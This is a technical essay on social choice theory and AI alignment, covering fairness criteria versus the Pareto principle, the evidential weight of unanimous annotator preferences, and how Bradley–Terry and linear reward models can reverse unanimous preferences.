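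A person who faces a rate of zero but pays a fixed tax of 0.5 has a utility of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A person who faces a rate of 100% doesn't work, pays nothing and also has a utility of 0. The two policies below use this indifference.

| Region | Tax per person under P | Tax per person under Q | Utility under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interior | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| West | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

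Both policies raise an average of 0.25 per person, and everyone is indifferent between them. A reform could take a very small fixed sum from each person in the East and give it to a person in the West. The libertarian weights count this reform as making things worse under P, because people in the East already pay more tax than people in the West, and as an improvement under Q, because people in the East pay less.

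Everyone is also indifferent between P with the reform and Q with the reform, so these two tie, just as P and Q do. But fairness ranks P above P with the reform, and Q with the reform above Q, so the overall ranking is a cycle. As with Ann and Bob, unanimous indifference connects two opposing fairness judgments.

In Sher's theorem, the essentially utilitarian structure that rules out cycles gives a person the same weight in any two situations where an extra unit of consumption adds the same amount to their utility. Libertarian weights meet this condition if incomes are fixed, because the tax a person pays then determines their utility. If people can adjust how much they work, a person's tax can change while their utility stays the same, and their weight changes with the tax. The proof assumes that the effort of earning income has a fixed value in terms of consumption, but Sher conjectures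 that a similar result holds without this assumption.

The result also raises a problem for surveys that ask people who deserves a tax cut most, such as the one Saez and Stantcheva ran. If a respondent has consistent views that are not essentially utilitarian, any weights fitted to the answers will contradict those views on some comparison.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet criticised the method in 2018 and argued that fairness should instead guide the choice of the functions that measure people's well-being. This is compatible with Sher's theorem, but a ranking built this way still ranks P and Q equally, so it cannot reflect the libertarian view that a person's tax bill matters even when utility is unchanged.

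### Preference-informed fairness

Researchers in machine learning have found a similar conflict with rules against discrimination. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For each task, someone specifies a measure of how similar two people are, such as the difference between their grades. The more similar they are, the closer their chances of each outcome must be.

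Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that individual fairness can hurt the people it should protect. In their example, a university assigns graduating students to interviews at a careers fair. Three students are equally qualified, but each prefers a different employer. Individual fairness requires all three to have the same chance of each interview, so the university cannot give each student their first choice.

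Suppose each student gets a utility of 1 from an interview with their preferred employer and 0 from any other. With equal chances, each has an expected utility of 1/3, but all three would have 1 if each interviewed with their preferred employer. Treating individual fairness as an absolute constraint therefore violates weak Pareto. Kim and colleagues prove that the best total utility without the constraint can exceed the best total with it by a factor as large as the number of possible outcomes.

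Envy-freeness, an older criterion, requires only that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own, so it allows every student to have their first choice. But it does not depend on qualifications. If a fourth student with much lower grades wants an interview with the same employer as the first, envy-freeness forbids giving the interview to the first student and nothing to the fourth.

Preference-informed individual fairness combines the two ideas. Let d(i, j) be the difference between persons i and j for the task, and let D measure the difference between two outcomes, or two lotteries over outcomes. For every pair i and j, there must be some alternative p that satisfies two conditions:

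- The difference D between p and what j receives is at most d(i, j).
- Person i likes what they actually receive at least as much as p.

The system may treat a person differently from similar people if that person likes the result at least as much as some outcome that individual fairness would have allowed. When the first student is compared with the second, the alternative is an interview with the second student's employer. The first student prefers their own interview, so the condition holds. The fourth student's low grades permit a large difference in treatment, so the university may give that student no interview. Any allocation that satisfies individual fairness or envy-freeness also satisfies the combined criterion.

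The preference-informed criterion removes the conflict with Pareto in the original example, but it does not ensure that people benefit. Kim and colleagues describe two equally large groups whose members are all similar and all want outcome p, which gives each of them a utility of 1, while q and r give them nothing. The system's operator gains slightly more than 0.5 per person from p, and 1 from giving q to a member of the first group or r to a member of the second. Under individual fairness, everyone must have the same chances, so the operator does best by giving everyone p. Under the preference-informed criterion, the operator can give q to the first group and r to the second. Everyone is then worse off than with p, but nobody envies anyone, because q and r are worthless to them all. Kim and colleagues suggest also requiring that total utility, or even each person's utility, be at least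 as high as under an individually fair solution.

The test can also conflict with Pareto when interviews are scarce. Suppose that employers X and Y can each interview one student, and that two equally qualified students would both get a utility of 10 from an interview with X, 1 from an interview with Y and 0 from no interview. Giving the first student the interview with X and the second the interview with Y is better for both than giving neither an interview. But it fails the test, because the second student would rather have X and the permitted difference is zero. Giving neither an interview passes. A coin toss like Diamond's, in which the winner gets X and the loser gets Y, also passes and gives each student an expected utility of 5.5, so the conflict arises only if the university cannot use a lottery.

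Preference-informed fairness is a test that an allocation passes or fails, and turning it into a ranking produces cycles again. When everyone counts as equally similar and the permitted difference is zero, the criterion is the same as envy-freeness. Tadenuma proved that a ranking contains cycles if it follows Pareto where Pareto applies and otherwise places envy-free allocations above the rest. A developer can therefore use preference-informed fairness to screen out unacceptable allocations, but not to settle every comparison that Pareto leaves undecided.

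## What unanimous agreement among users or annotators shows

The conflicts described so far arise only if we accept that unanimous preference settles how two options rank. The examples made this easy to accept because they gave each user's utilities, and an extra cent clearly left both users better off. A developer has only people's answers to questions, not their utilities. How much a unanimous answer proves depends on what the question was, who answered it and what those people believed.

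### Three kinds of preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference that work on AI alignment often confuses. Welfare preferences concern only how outcomes affect a person's own life. All-things-considered preferences concern which outcome is better overall, so they include the person's moral and social views. Elicited preferences are whatever answers an alignment method collects. Their example is a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. If most users say they would enjoy this, their answers are good evidence about their immediate welfare. But some of the same users may think the model should not generate the stories, because they belong to other people.

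The meaning of weak Pareto changes with the kind of preference that goes into it.

| What the utilities record | What a violation of weak Pareto means | How confidentiality can count |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's own welfare | everyone is worse off | through its effects on users |
| Each user's all-things-considered view | everyone thinks the choice is worse | through users' own views about it |
| Annotators' comparisons by a given standard | the system ignores a judgment that all annotators share | through the standard and how annotators read it |

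If the utilities represent welfare, they exclude the users' moral views as well as the designer's. Suppose both users would rather forgo a cent than have the assistant disclose the file. Weak Pareto for welfare still ranks B+ above A, so a principle that people defend by appeal to unanimity overrides a unanimous moral judgment. John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences with the general good. He thinks one should either link preferences with what ought to happen, as democracy does, or link each person's good with the general good.

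Annotators' comparisons are further from welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for themselves. If every annotator marks x as less harmful than y, a system that ranks y higher contradicts their shared judgment but makes no annotator worse off. Kaplow and Shavell's complaint that everyone loses therefore does not apply. The developer still has a reason to follow the annotators, since their agreement is evidence about which answer is more harmful, but other evidence can outweigh it.

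An annotator's answer may not express what the annotator thinks. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, notes that voters can unanimously elect a candidate even though some of them prefer another, typically because they vote strategically. The election is legitimate, but the Pareto principle does not apply to it because the voters' preferences were not unanimous. Similarly, an annotator may choose the answer the developer seems to want.

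### Rankings that already include rights

Suppose user 1 considers keeping a confidence worth 2 units of utility as a matter of principle, while user 2 considers it worth nothing. If their all-things-considered utilities include these views, A goes from (5, 5) to (7, 5), and B+ stays at (5.01, 5.01). User 1 now prefers A and user 2 still prefers B+, so weak Pareto no longer applies and the designer can rank A first.

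A conflict with weak Pareto now requires both users to prefer the disclosure. User 1 would have to value confidentiality at less than 0.01, the utility of the extra cent. In that case even the owner of the file thinks the disclosure is better overall and may be willing to waive the right to confidentiality.

The Kaplow–Shavell theorem still applies to these new utilities, so under its conditions confidentiality can affect the ranking only to the extent that users care about it. This is enough for a designer who wants to respect users' moral views, but not for one who thinks rights matter more than users believe.

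Counting all-things-considered views also gives everyone a say over user 1's file, just as the neighbours' tastes could outweigh Ann's in decisions about her own bedroom walls. Pareto conflicts are rarer when people's rankings take rights into account, but a majority that gives a right little weight can still override it.

### The taste for fairness

Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, defend a broad account of well-being that covers anything a person values, including aesthetic fulfilment and feelings for others. Someone with what they call a taste for fairness might feel better knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, just as someone else enjoys art or fine wine. Kaplow and Shavell count this taste at whatever weight people actually place on it, which is an empirical question, but give no weight to fairness as an independent principle. They think an analyst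 should not decide what other people ought to value.

This can give rights considerable weight. If each of 1,000 users values the assistant's discretion at 0.01, a policy of disclosing files reduces total value by 10, before counting the harm to anyone whose file it discloses. But if the policy threatens the files of only ten users and nobody else cares, the loss is only 0.1. People often want rights to protect a minority from others' indifference, but here that indifference reduces the protection.

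The approach also treats a moral judgment, such as a user's view that the assistant should keep confidences, as a want. If her concern were only a taste, the developer could serve her equally well by painlessly persuading her to stop caring. But if it is a judgment about how the assistant should behave, she would say that this avoids the problem. *Should we all be welfare economists?*, an essay by a colleague of Kaplow and Shavell, objects more generally that people do not always value their own well-being most, and it looks for the foundations of rights in the other things that people might rationally value.

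Kaplow and Shavell say that their main arguments also work with other accounts of well-being, so one could leave moral judgments out of well-being. But that would weaken their argument that people would unanimously reject a notion of fairness that made them all worse off, in which case they ask to whom one is being fair. If well-being excludes moral judgments, people might not reject such a notion, because both users might willingly give up a cent to keep the file private. If well-being includes them, "worse off" already takes users' concern for fairness into account, so a fairness rule can make everyone worse off only if they care less about fairness than about what they would gain without the rule. The argument then works against a designer who imposes a fairness rule that users hardly value, but not against one who acts on users' own convictions.

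### Agreement that rests on opposed beliefs

Mongin argues that unanimous preference has no authority if people hold it for conflicting reasons, and calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour, and an international organisation is willing to build it. One group expects the bridge to end the country's old way of life and welcomes this. The others value the old way of life and expect the bridge only to make life slightly more convenient. Mongin thinks the organisation should not justify the bridge by their agreement. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

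Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between two versions of an assistant. One keeps the team's files private and the other shares them, but neither Ann nor Bob knows which is which. Each gets a utility of 1 from the version they want and 0 from the other.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the files to be | private | shared |
| Probability that version 1 keeps them private | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility from version 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
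| Expected utility from version 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both prefer version 1, so weak Pareto ranks it higher. But each version satisfies exactly one of them, so total utility is 1 either way. Once they learn which version is which, one of them will want to switch.

Mongin argues that someone who ranks options for a group needs reasons drawn from the members' own beliefs and values, and that a bare preference is not a reason. Here the members' reasons conflict, so their agreement supports neither version. This can happen even when everyone is rational. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, such cases arise whenever two people's probabilities differ at all and they disagree about which of two outcomes is better.

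Differences in belief also make it hard to extend Harsanyi's approach. If the social ranking must satisfy both expected utility theory and weak Pareto, then, under some technical conditions, it must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Mongin notes that applying Pareto only where people agree on both probabilities and utilities removes this difficulty.

However, people's different reasons do not always undermine their agreement. If Ann trades storage for Bob's working time, they agree because their tastes differ, and both can be right about what they will get. In the example with the two versions, Ann and Bob cannot both have accurate probabilities. Mongin's objection is therefore more convincing when beliefs conflict than when only tastes do. The objection also doesn't help a designer avoid the Kaplow–Shavell theorem, because in the lottery with a 1% chance of a free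 year of service, both users know the odds and want the same prize, so their agreement is genuine.

Even when people agree on how likely something is, their combined information can show that they are wrong. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back without telling the other. Suppose both know that 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black, and each is asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew one. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%. If both say 10%, an observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Both people considered this unlikely, but they would change their minds if they heard each other's answers. Annotators who work separately and notice different things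 can likewise agree on a judgment that they would reject if they shared what they had noticed.

A developer cannot detect any of this from a record of which answer each annotator chose. Asking annotators why they prefer an answer and what they expect it to lead to would help.

### Intrusive preferences, low expectations and absent people

Agreement can also rest on preferences about other people's lives, as it does for Prude and Lewd. If all the annotators prefer that Bob's assistant doesn't swear, their agreement shows what they think of swearing, but not that Bob's chats are better without it.

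Sen's worry about people who have learned to want little applies to unanimous preferences too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that oppressive norms can lead people to prefer what is against their own interests. Suppose two carers grew up believing they should never rest while there is housework to do. Both want the assistant to fill their free hour with more chores, although both would be better off resting. Pareto for preferences favours the chores, while Pareto for well-being favours resting. A developer who goes by well-being has to overrule both carers, and could easily be wrong about what is good for them. Asking them again after they have tried resting for an hour would be safer than relying on their first answer or the developer's guess.

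When preferences are spurious or adapted, an option everyone prefers may not be better for them. This does not justify giving rights independent weight, because a welfarist can accept all these criticisms, correct the utilities and then apply the theorems.

Agreement also shows less when some of the people affected are left out. Suppose the assistant can disclose an outsider's file, which raises the utility of each of 100 users from 5 to 5.01 and lowers the outsider's from 5 to 1. Every user prefers the disclosure, so weak Pareto favours it if only users count. If the outsider counts too, the principle no longer applies, and disclosure lowers total utility by 3. The copyright example has the same structure, since the authors are not among the users who say they would enjoy the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

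They also warn that if most annotators are insensitive to certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy they discuss is to select annotators from the people an answer is most likely to hurt, who also tend to know more about its effects. This improves the evidence about harm even if the developer does not think those people's interests should count for more.

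### How stable annotators' answers are

Agreement among users or annotators shows little if they would answer differently the next day. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100 for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) differed by at least 15 points.

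The corresponding figure for PluriHarms is 36%, but it includes pairs where one prompt really is more harmful than the other. Among 281 pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of it 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same prompt and answer. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, which are responses from people who have no real opinion. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. All 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so we cannot infer that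 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes.

The instability also affects group judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency and high ratings could be linked partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. They also accept that people may have stable preferences when one of two answers is clearly better, so results from rating scales may overstate the instability of simple comparisons.

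Unstable answers can both create and hide unanimity. If three annotators have no opinion and choose at random between two answers, they will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. If ten people all prefer x but each marks the wrong answer 10% of the time, all ten will mark x only about 35% of the time. A developer who treats unanimity as decisive therefore needs to use enough annotators to make chance agreement unlikely, and to repeat questions to find out how often annotators make mistakes.

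### When several answers are acceptable

Comparisons that force a choice cannot record indifference. Annotators may split evenly because none of them sees a difference between two answers, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. The data look the same in both cases, but Pareto indifference applies only in the first, where it requires the answers to be ranked as tied.

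In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept more than one answer to a prompt. Each of the 107 prompts came with three answers, and three participants judged each prompt, marking every answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted answer discards the other.

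Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different cultural and historical perspectives coexist. The 79% figure alone is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged (625 of 963), and if each judgment independently had that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written explanations are better evidence, since some defend the discarded answers on local, practical or cultural grounds.

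The study does show how much picking a single winner can distort the result. Answers in position A won for 57 prompts and had majority support for 79. Those in position B won for 36 and had majority support for 80, and those in position C won for 14 and had majority support for 73. With only three judges per prompt, ties are common, so A's lead may be due largely to how the researchers broke them. A developer who saw only the winners would conclude that the answers in position C were usually poor, although most participants accepted them for about two thirds of the prompts.

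### Judging a transplant policy for others

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare pairs of policies for allocating donor hearts, with each policy described by six outcomes. The respondents judged what would be best for patients, so their answers were all-things-considered preferences. The researchers used about 40 answers per person to estimate the weight each person gave to each outcome, and then averaged the weights.

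| Outcome | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| Survival on the waiting list after one year | 0.28 |
| Transplants within one year | 0.12 |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance that hearts travel (less is better) | 0.04 |

Biologically disadvantaged patients are those with blood type O or an immune profile that makes a match difficult. Fairness to disadvantaged patients has about a fifth of the total weight. Suppose two policies differ only in which of two patients gets a heart, and the patients are equally ill and would gain the same number of years. If only one comes from a disadvantaged community, the policy that gives that patient the heart ranks higher under the averaged weights, whereas the two policies would tie in an impartial ranking based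 only on patients' welfare.

Yet the method satisfies weak Pareto for the respondents, because if every respondent's estimated weights favour the same policy, the averaged weights do too. So the same ranking can be welfarist with respect to the respondents' utilities while using non-welfare information about the patients.

Agreement among the respondents does not show that a policy is better for every patient. In one of the study's comparisons, a policy led to 692 fewer deaths per year on the waiting list than the alternative, but also to 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Even if all 26 respondents had preferred that policy, it would not have been a Pareto improvement for patients, because some would have lost their chance of a heart. The respondents also disagreed about fairness. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients had a standard deviation of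 0.16, larger than its average of 0.10.

Zilberstein and colleagues used the averaged weights to design a new allocation policy and tested it in a simulation with patient data from 2019. The new policy achieved 95% of the score of an ideal policy with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. A simpler policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years achieved 92%. These scores measure how well each policy serves the respondents' averaged weights, not whether those weights are right for patients.

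The estimated weights predicted 76% of the respondents' answers to ten further comparisons. The method assumes that a large enough gain in one outcome can always make up for a loss in another. A respondent who thinks that transplants for disadvantaged patients should never fall below some minimum cannot express this as a weight. Language models that also read respondents' written explanations predicted no better, which suggests that the simple weights did not miss much, although only 13 people had given explanations. The comparisons also left out how the system reaches its decisions, so a respondent who thought that every patient had a right to an explanation or an appeal could not express this.

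## Unanimity in reward models trained on pooled comparisons

Even if annotators' agreement is genuine and stable, so that a developer has good reason to respect it, the usual training method can produce a reward model that gives a lower reward to the output everyone prefers than to an alternative. Whether this happens depends on the model's features, which outputs annotators compare and how the developer fits the rewards.

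### Fitting a Bradley–Terry model

The most common kind of reward model takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each output y a reward r(y) and assumes that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to another output z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 means that the better output wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The developer looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. This means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of the loss

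log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))).

In the first section's example, where seventy annotators prefer a blunt answer and thirty a gentle one, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is log(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if each of the hundred annotators chose the gentle answer 30% of the time, because the training loss, summed over all comparisons, does not depend on who made which choice.

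### Why the fitted ranking can match a Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what happens when a reward model is trained on pooled comparisons from annotators who really disagree. In their ideal case, the developer knows the exact share of annotators who prefer each output to every other, draws both outputs in a comparison from the same distribution, and can assign any reward to any output. If a best set of finite rewards exists, it ranks outputs by their Borda scores. An output's Borda score here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another output drawn at random.

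The proof is short. At the best fit, a slight change in r(y) cannot reduce the loss, and this implies that

Borda score of y = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn z.

In other words, the model predicts each output's average win rate correctly. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

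A reward model fitted to every voter's comparisons in the first section's 23-voter election would therefore rank Z above Y, by 25 wins to 24, although most voters prefer Y to Z.

The ideal case satisfies weak Pareto. Suppose everyone prefers y to z and each person has a consistent ranking. Anyone who prefers z to a third output also prefers y to that output, so y does at least as well as z against every other output. Since y also wins every direct comparison with z, it has the higher Borda score and the higher reward.

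But as in any Borda count, the ranking depends on which other outputs are included. Suppose there is also a reworded copy of Z that all 23 voters consider as good as Z, and a tie counts as half a win. Y now has 37 wins and each version of Z has 36.5, so Y comes first. Halpern and colleagues think such near-duplicates are especially likely when a language model writes the outputs, because it tends to produce many versions of the same answer.

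Some developers replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. In the original election X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so all three would tie.

### A linear reward that reverses a unanimous preference

A real reward model has to score outputs that no annotator has seen, so it cannot give each output an independent reward and instead calculates the reward from the output's features. In the simplest case the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of those features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this restriction can violate unanimity, even if every annotator's preferences are linear in the same features.

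Their construction uses three outputs and a near-copy of each. The version below names the two features detail and warmth and measures both relative to output c. Two thirds of the annotators give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3. The other third give detail a weight of −1 and ignore warmth. Every annotator compares every pair and picks the output with the higher utility. The last column shows the best linear Bradley–Terry reward, which has weights of about 0.42 on detail and 0.09 on warmth.

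| Output | Detail, warmth | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

All annotators prefer c′ to c, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is shorter, but the model gives c the higher reward.

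The reason is easier to see without the near-copies. The majority rank the outputs a, b, c and the minority rank them in reverse, so the best fit puts equal gaps of about 0.47 between neighbouring outputs. Since a and b differ by one unit of detail, detail must have weight 0.47. But b and c differ by one unit of detail and one of warmth, so warmth must have weight zero. The model therefore rewards only detail and ranks c above c′, which is slightly less detailed.

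Adding the near-copies hardly changes these weights. The copies repeat each disputed comparison four times, while the unanimous comparison is between c′ and c, which are almost the same output. Weights that ranked c′ and c correctly would reduce the loss on that pair only slightly and would fit the disputed comparisons worse.

The published proof gives the first group equal weights on both features, which would make them prefer c to c′. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that one set of weights in the proof is incorrect but that the theorem holds with corrected weights. In the table, the majority only need to value warmth more than twice as much as detail.

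The theorem applies not only to the Bradley–Terry loss but to any loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never lower for a worse mistake, provided that some reward gap gives a lower loss than a gap of zero. Most losses that developers use for comparisons meet these conditions. Ge and colleagues also show that the same methods fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to rank every pair as the majority does whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can produce.

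### The rule that Ge and colleagues propose

Fitting the model to majority verdicts restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on majority verdicts sometimes reverses a unanimous preference. Such a rule cannot distinguish a unanimous preference from a 51 to 49 split. When no linear reward can match all the verdicts, the rule must reverse at least one, which may be unanimous.

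Their alternative is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works on a fixed list of outputs:

1. Consider only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Among the outputs that come first in some such ranking, put the one with the most majority wins first.
3. Keep that choice fixed, fill the second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

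In the example, this gives the majority's own ranking, with c′ above c, using weights of 0.25 on detail and 1 on warmth. So the two features were sufficient for a reward that respects unanimity, but the Bradley–Terry loss led to a different one. The restriction on rewards also contributes to the failure, because the same loss would rank c′ above c if rewards were unrestricted.

The rule requires only a list of which pairs are unanimous and which output wins each majority contest, but it assumes that every annotator's ranking is linear in the model's features. Without that assumption, there may be no linear ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule has no ranking to select.

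### Larger models and better-balanced data

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that switching to a more flexible model does not guarantee unanimity. The paper treats written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity is more common among three principles than among hundreds of annotators, and a violation is harder to excuse, because the model then gives the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

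Their first theorem concerns rewards that are polynomials in the features. For any maximum degree d, they construct a set of d(d + 1) + 2 outputs on which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference, which means 8 outputs for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The second theorem extends the result to small neural networks with one hidden layer whose parameters stay within suitable limits. Three voters are enough in both cases.

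Every model of fixed size has a bad set of outputs, but for any given set, a flexible enough model can assign each output its own reward, which restores the Borda ranking and unanimity. The theorems therefore do not show that a large reward model often makes this mistake. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

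Adding features can also expose cycles in annotators' preferences that no reward model can fit exactly. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three outputs in which two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the model's features cannot distinguish the first output from the third, it has to predict an even split between them. If they can, the model has to fit the whole cycle. A perfect fit would require each output to score log 2 more than the next one in the cycle, which is impossible. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit. This tradeoff limits how well rewards can predict win rates, but it does not stop them from respecting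 unanimity, since a Borda ranking respects unanimous preferences even when majorities form cycles.

Hollender and Kraiczy find a more promising remedy in the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one output's features to the other's. In the example with six outputs, the long arrows between a, b and c dominate the fit, and the very short arrow from c to c′ has little effect. They prove that if the arrows instead all have the same length and point equally in all directions, a linear reward respects unanimity for every possible pair of outputs, including pairs that nobody has compared. This requires at least two voters with different preferences, and a smooth, convex loss that is bounded below and always pushes towards the preferred output.

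Both conditions on the arrows matter, because a violation can still occur if their directions are uniform but their lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each comparison. Covering all directions is harder with hundreds of features and may require new comparisons. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons, so it does not establish how many a developer would need.

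Even perfectly balanced data does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this condition is desirable. If 51% of votes favour one set of weights and 49% favour another, the condition requires the model to adopt the first set entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would require it to adopt the second. They suggest that a compromise between the two may often be better.

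### The smallest correction that restores unanimity

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far a linear reward has to bend. They add a separate correction to each output's reward:

reward of c = weighted sum of c's features + correction for c.

A linear program then minimizes the sum of the corrections' absolute values while making every unanimous preference hold by at least a chosen margin η. It also enforces majority preferences, except some that it drops to break cycles, and keeps each feature's weight between −1 and 1. Unlike the rule of Ge and colleagues, the program always has a solution, because the corrections alone could produce any ranking.

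The six outputs in the table need no correction if the margin η is at most 0.025, because the weights 0.25 and 1 already work. With m outputs, the total correction is about ηm²/4 in the worst case, and some sets of preferences need at least half of that. The total stays bounded as the number of outputs grows if the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/m². A bounded total is weak evidence that people's preferences are nearly linear, though, since ranking the outputs by corrections alone, without the features, also requires a total of at most ηm²/4.

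A developer cannot use the corrections for new outputs, and the weights may be poor without them. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one annotator and four outputs, whose only feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The annotator ranks the outputs −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The smallest total correction comes with a slightly negative weight, which on its own reverses four of the six preferences, whereas any positive weight would reverse only two. A second program therefore adds a penalty for each preference that the weights get wrong. In this example it finds a positive weight, but the total correction rises from about 3.0 to 4.95.

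They tested both programs on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They used 500 groups, 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table shows how many preferences the weights reversed without the corrections.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
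| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest correction with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The first row is evidence that the failure occurs with real preferences and is fairly rare, at about one unanimous preference in 45. Without features, each group's four statements would need a correction of at most 4η, which adds up to at most 0.02 over 500 groups at the margin used. The smallest total correction with the features was about 0.002, so they reduced the correction needed by about nine tenths relative to that bound. The percentages count the same preferences that the two programs were designed to satisfy, so they do not show how well the weights would rank new statements.

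### Why a broken unanimity is no sign of respect for rights

Earlier sections showed that a ranking that gives confidentiality weight of its own will violate weak Pareto under certain conditions. But a violation is not a sign that a reward model gives weight to something other than people's preferences.

In the six-output counterexample, the fitted reward is about 0.03 times the majority's utility minus 0.39 times the minority's. The reward depends only on the annotators' utilities, so the ranking is welfarist with respect to them. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, because two outputs that do not differ in utility for either group get the same reward. It violates weak Pareto because the minority's utility has a negative weight. The minority is a third of the annotators, and its weight is negative because two weights cannot fit all the comparisons, not because of any right or fairness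 rule.

A reward model can also depart from welfarism without anyone intending it, because it calculates rewards from an output's features, which need not be facts about people's utilities. Suppose the annotators care only about how useful an answer is, and one feature records whether the answer keeps a file private. If the model has no good measure of usefulness, and the useful answers in the training data mostly kept files private, training will give privacy a positive weight. The model then ranks a private answer above an equally useful one that discloses the file, which violates Pareto indifference.

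This shows that training on comparisons doesn't commit a developer to welfarism, but it doesn't establish that the model respects confidentiality, because the weight depends on a chance correlation in the data. If the useful answers had mostly disclosed files, the same method would have rewarded disclosure. And if annotators do value privacy, the weight may only reflect their preferences, so it gives the right to confidentiality no standing apart from them.

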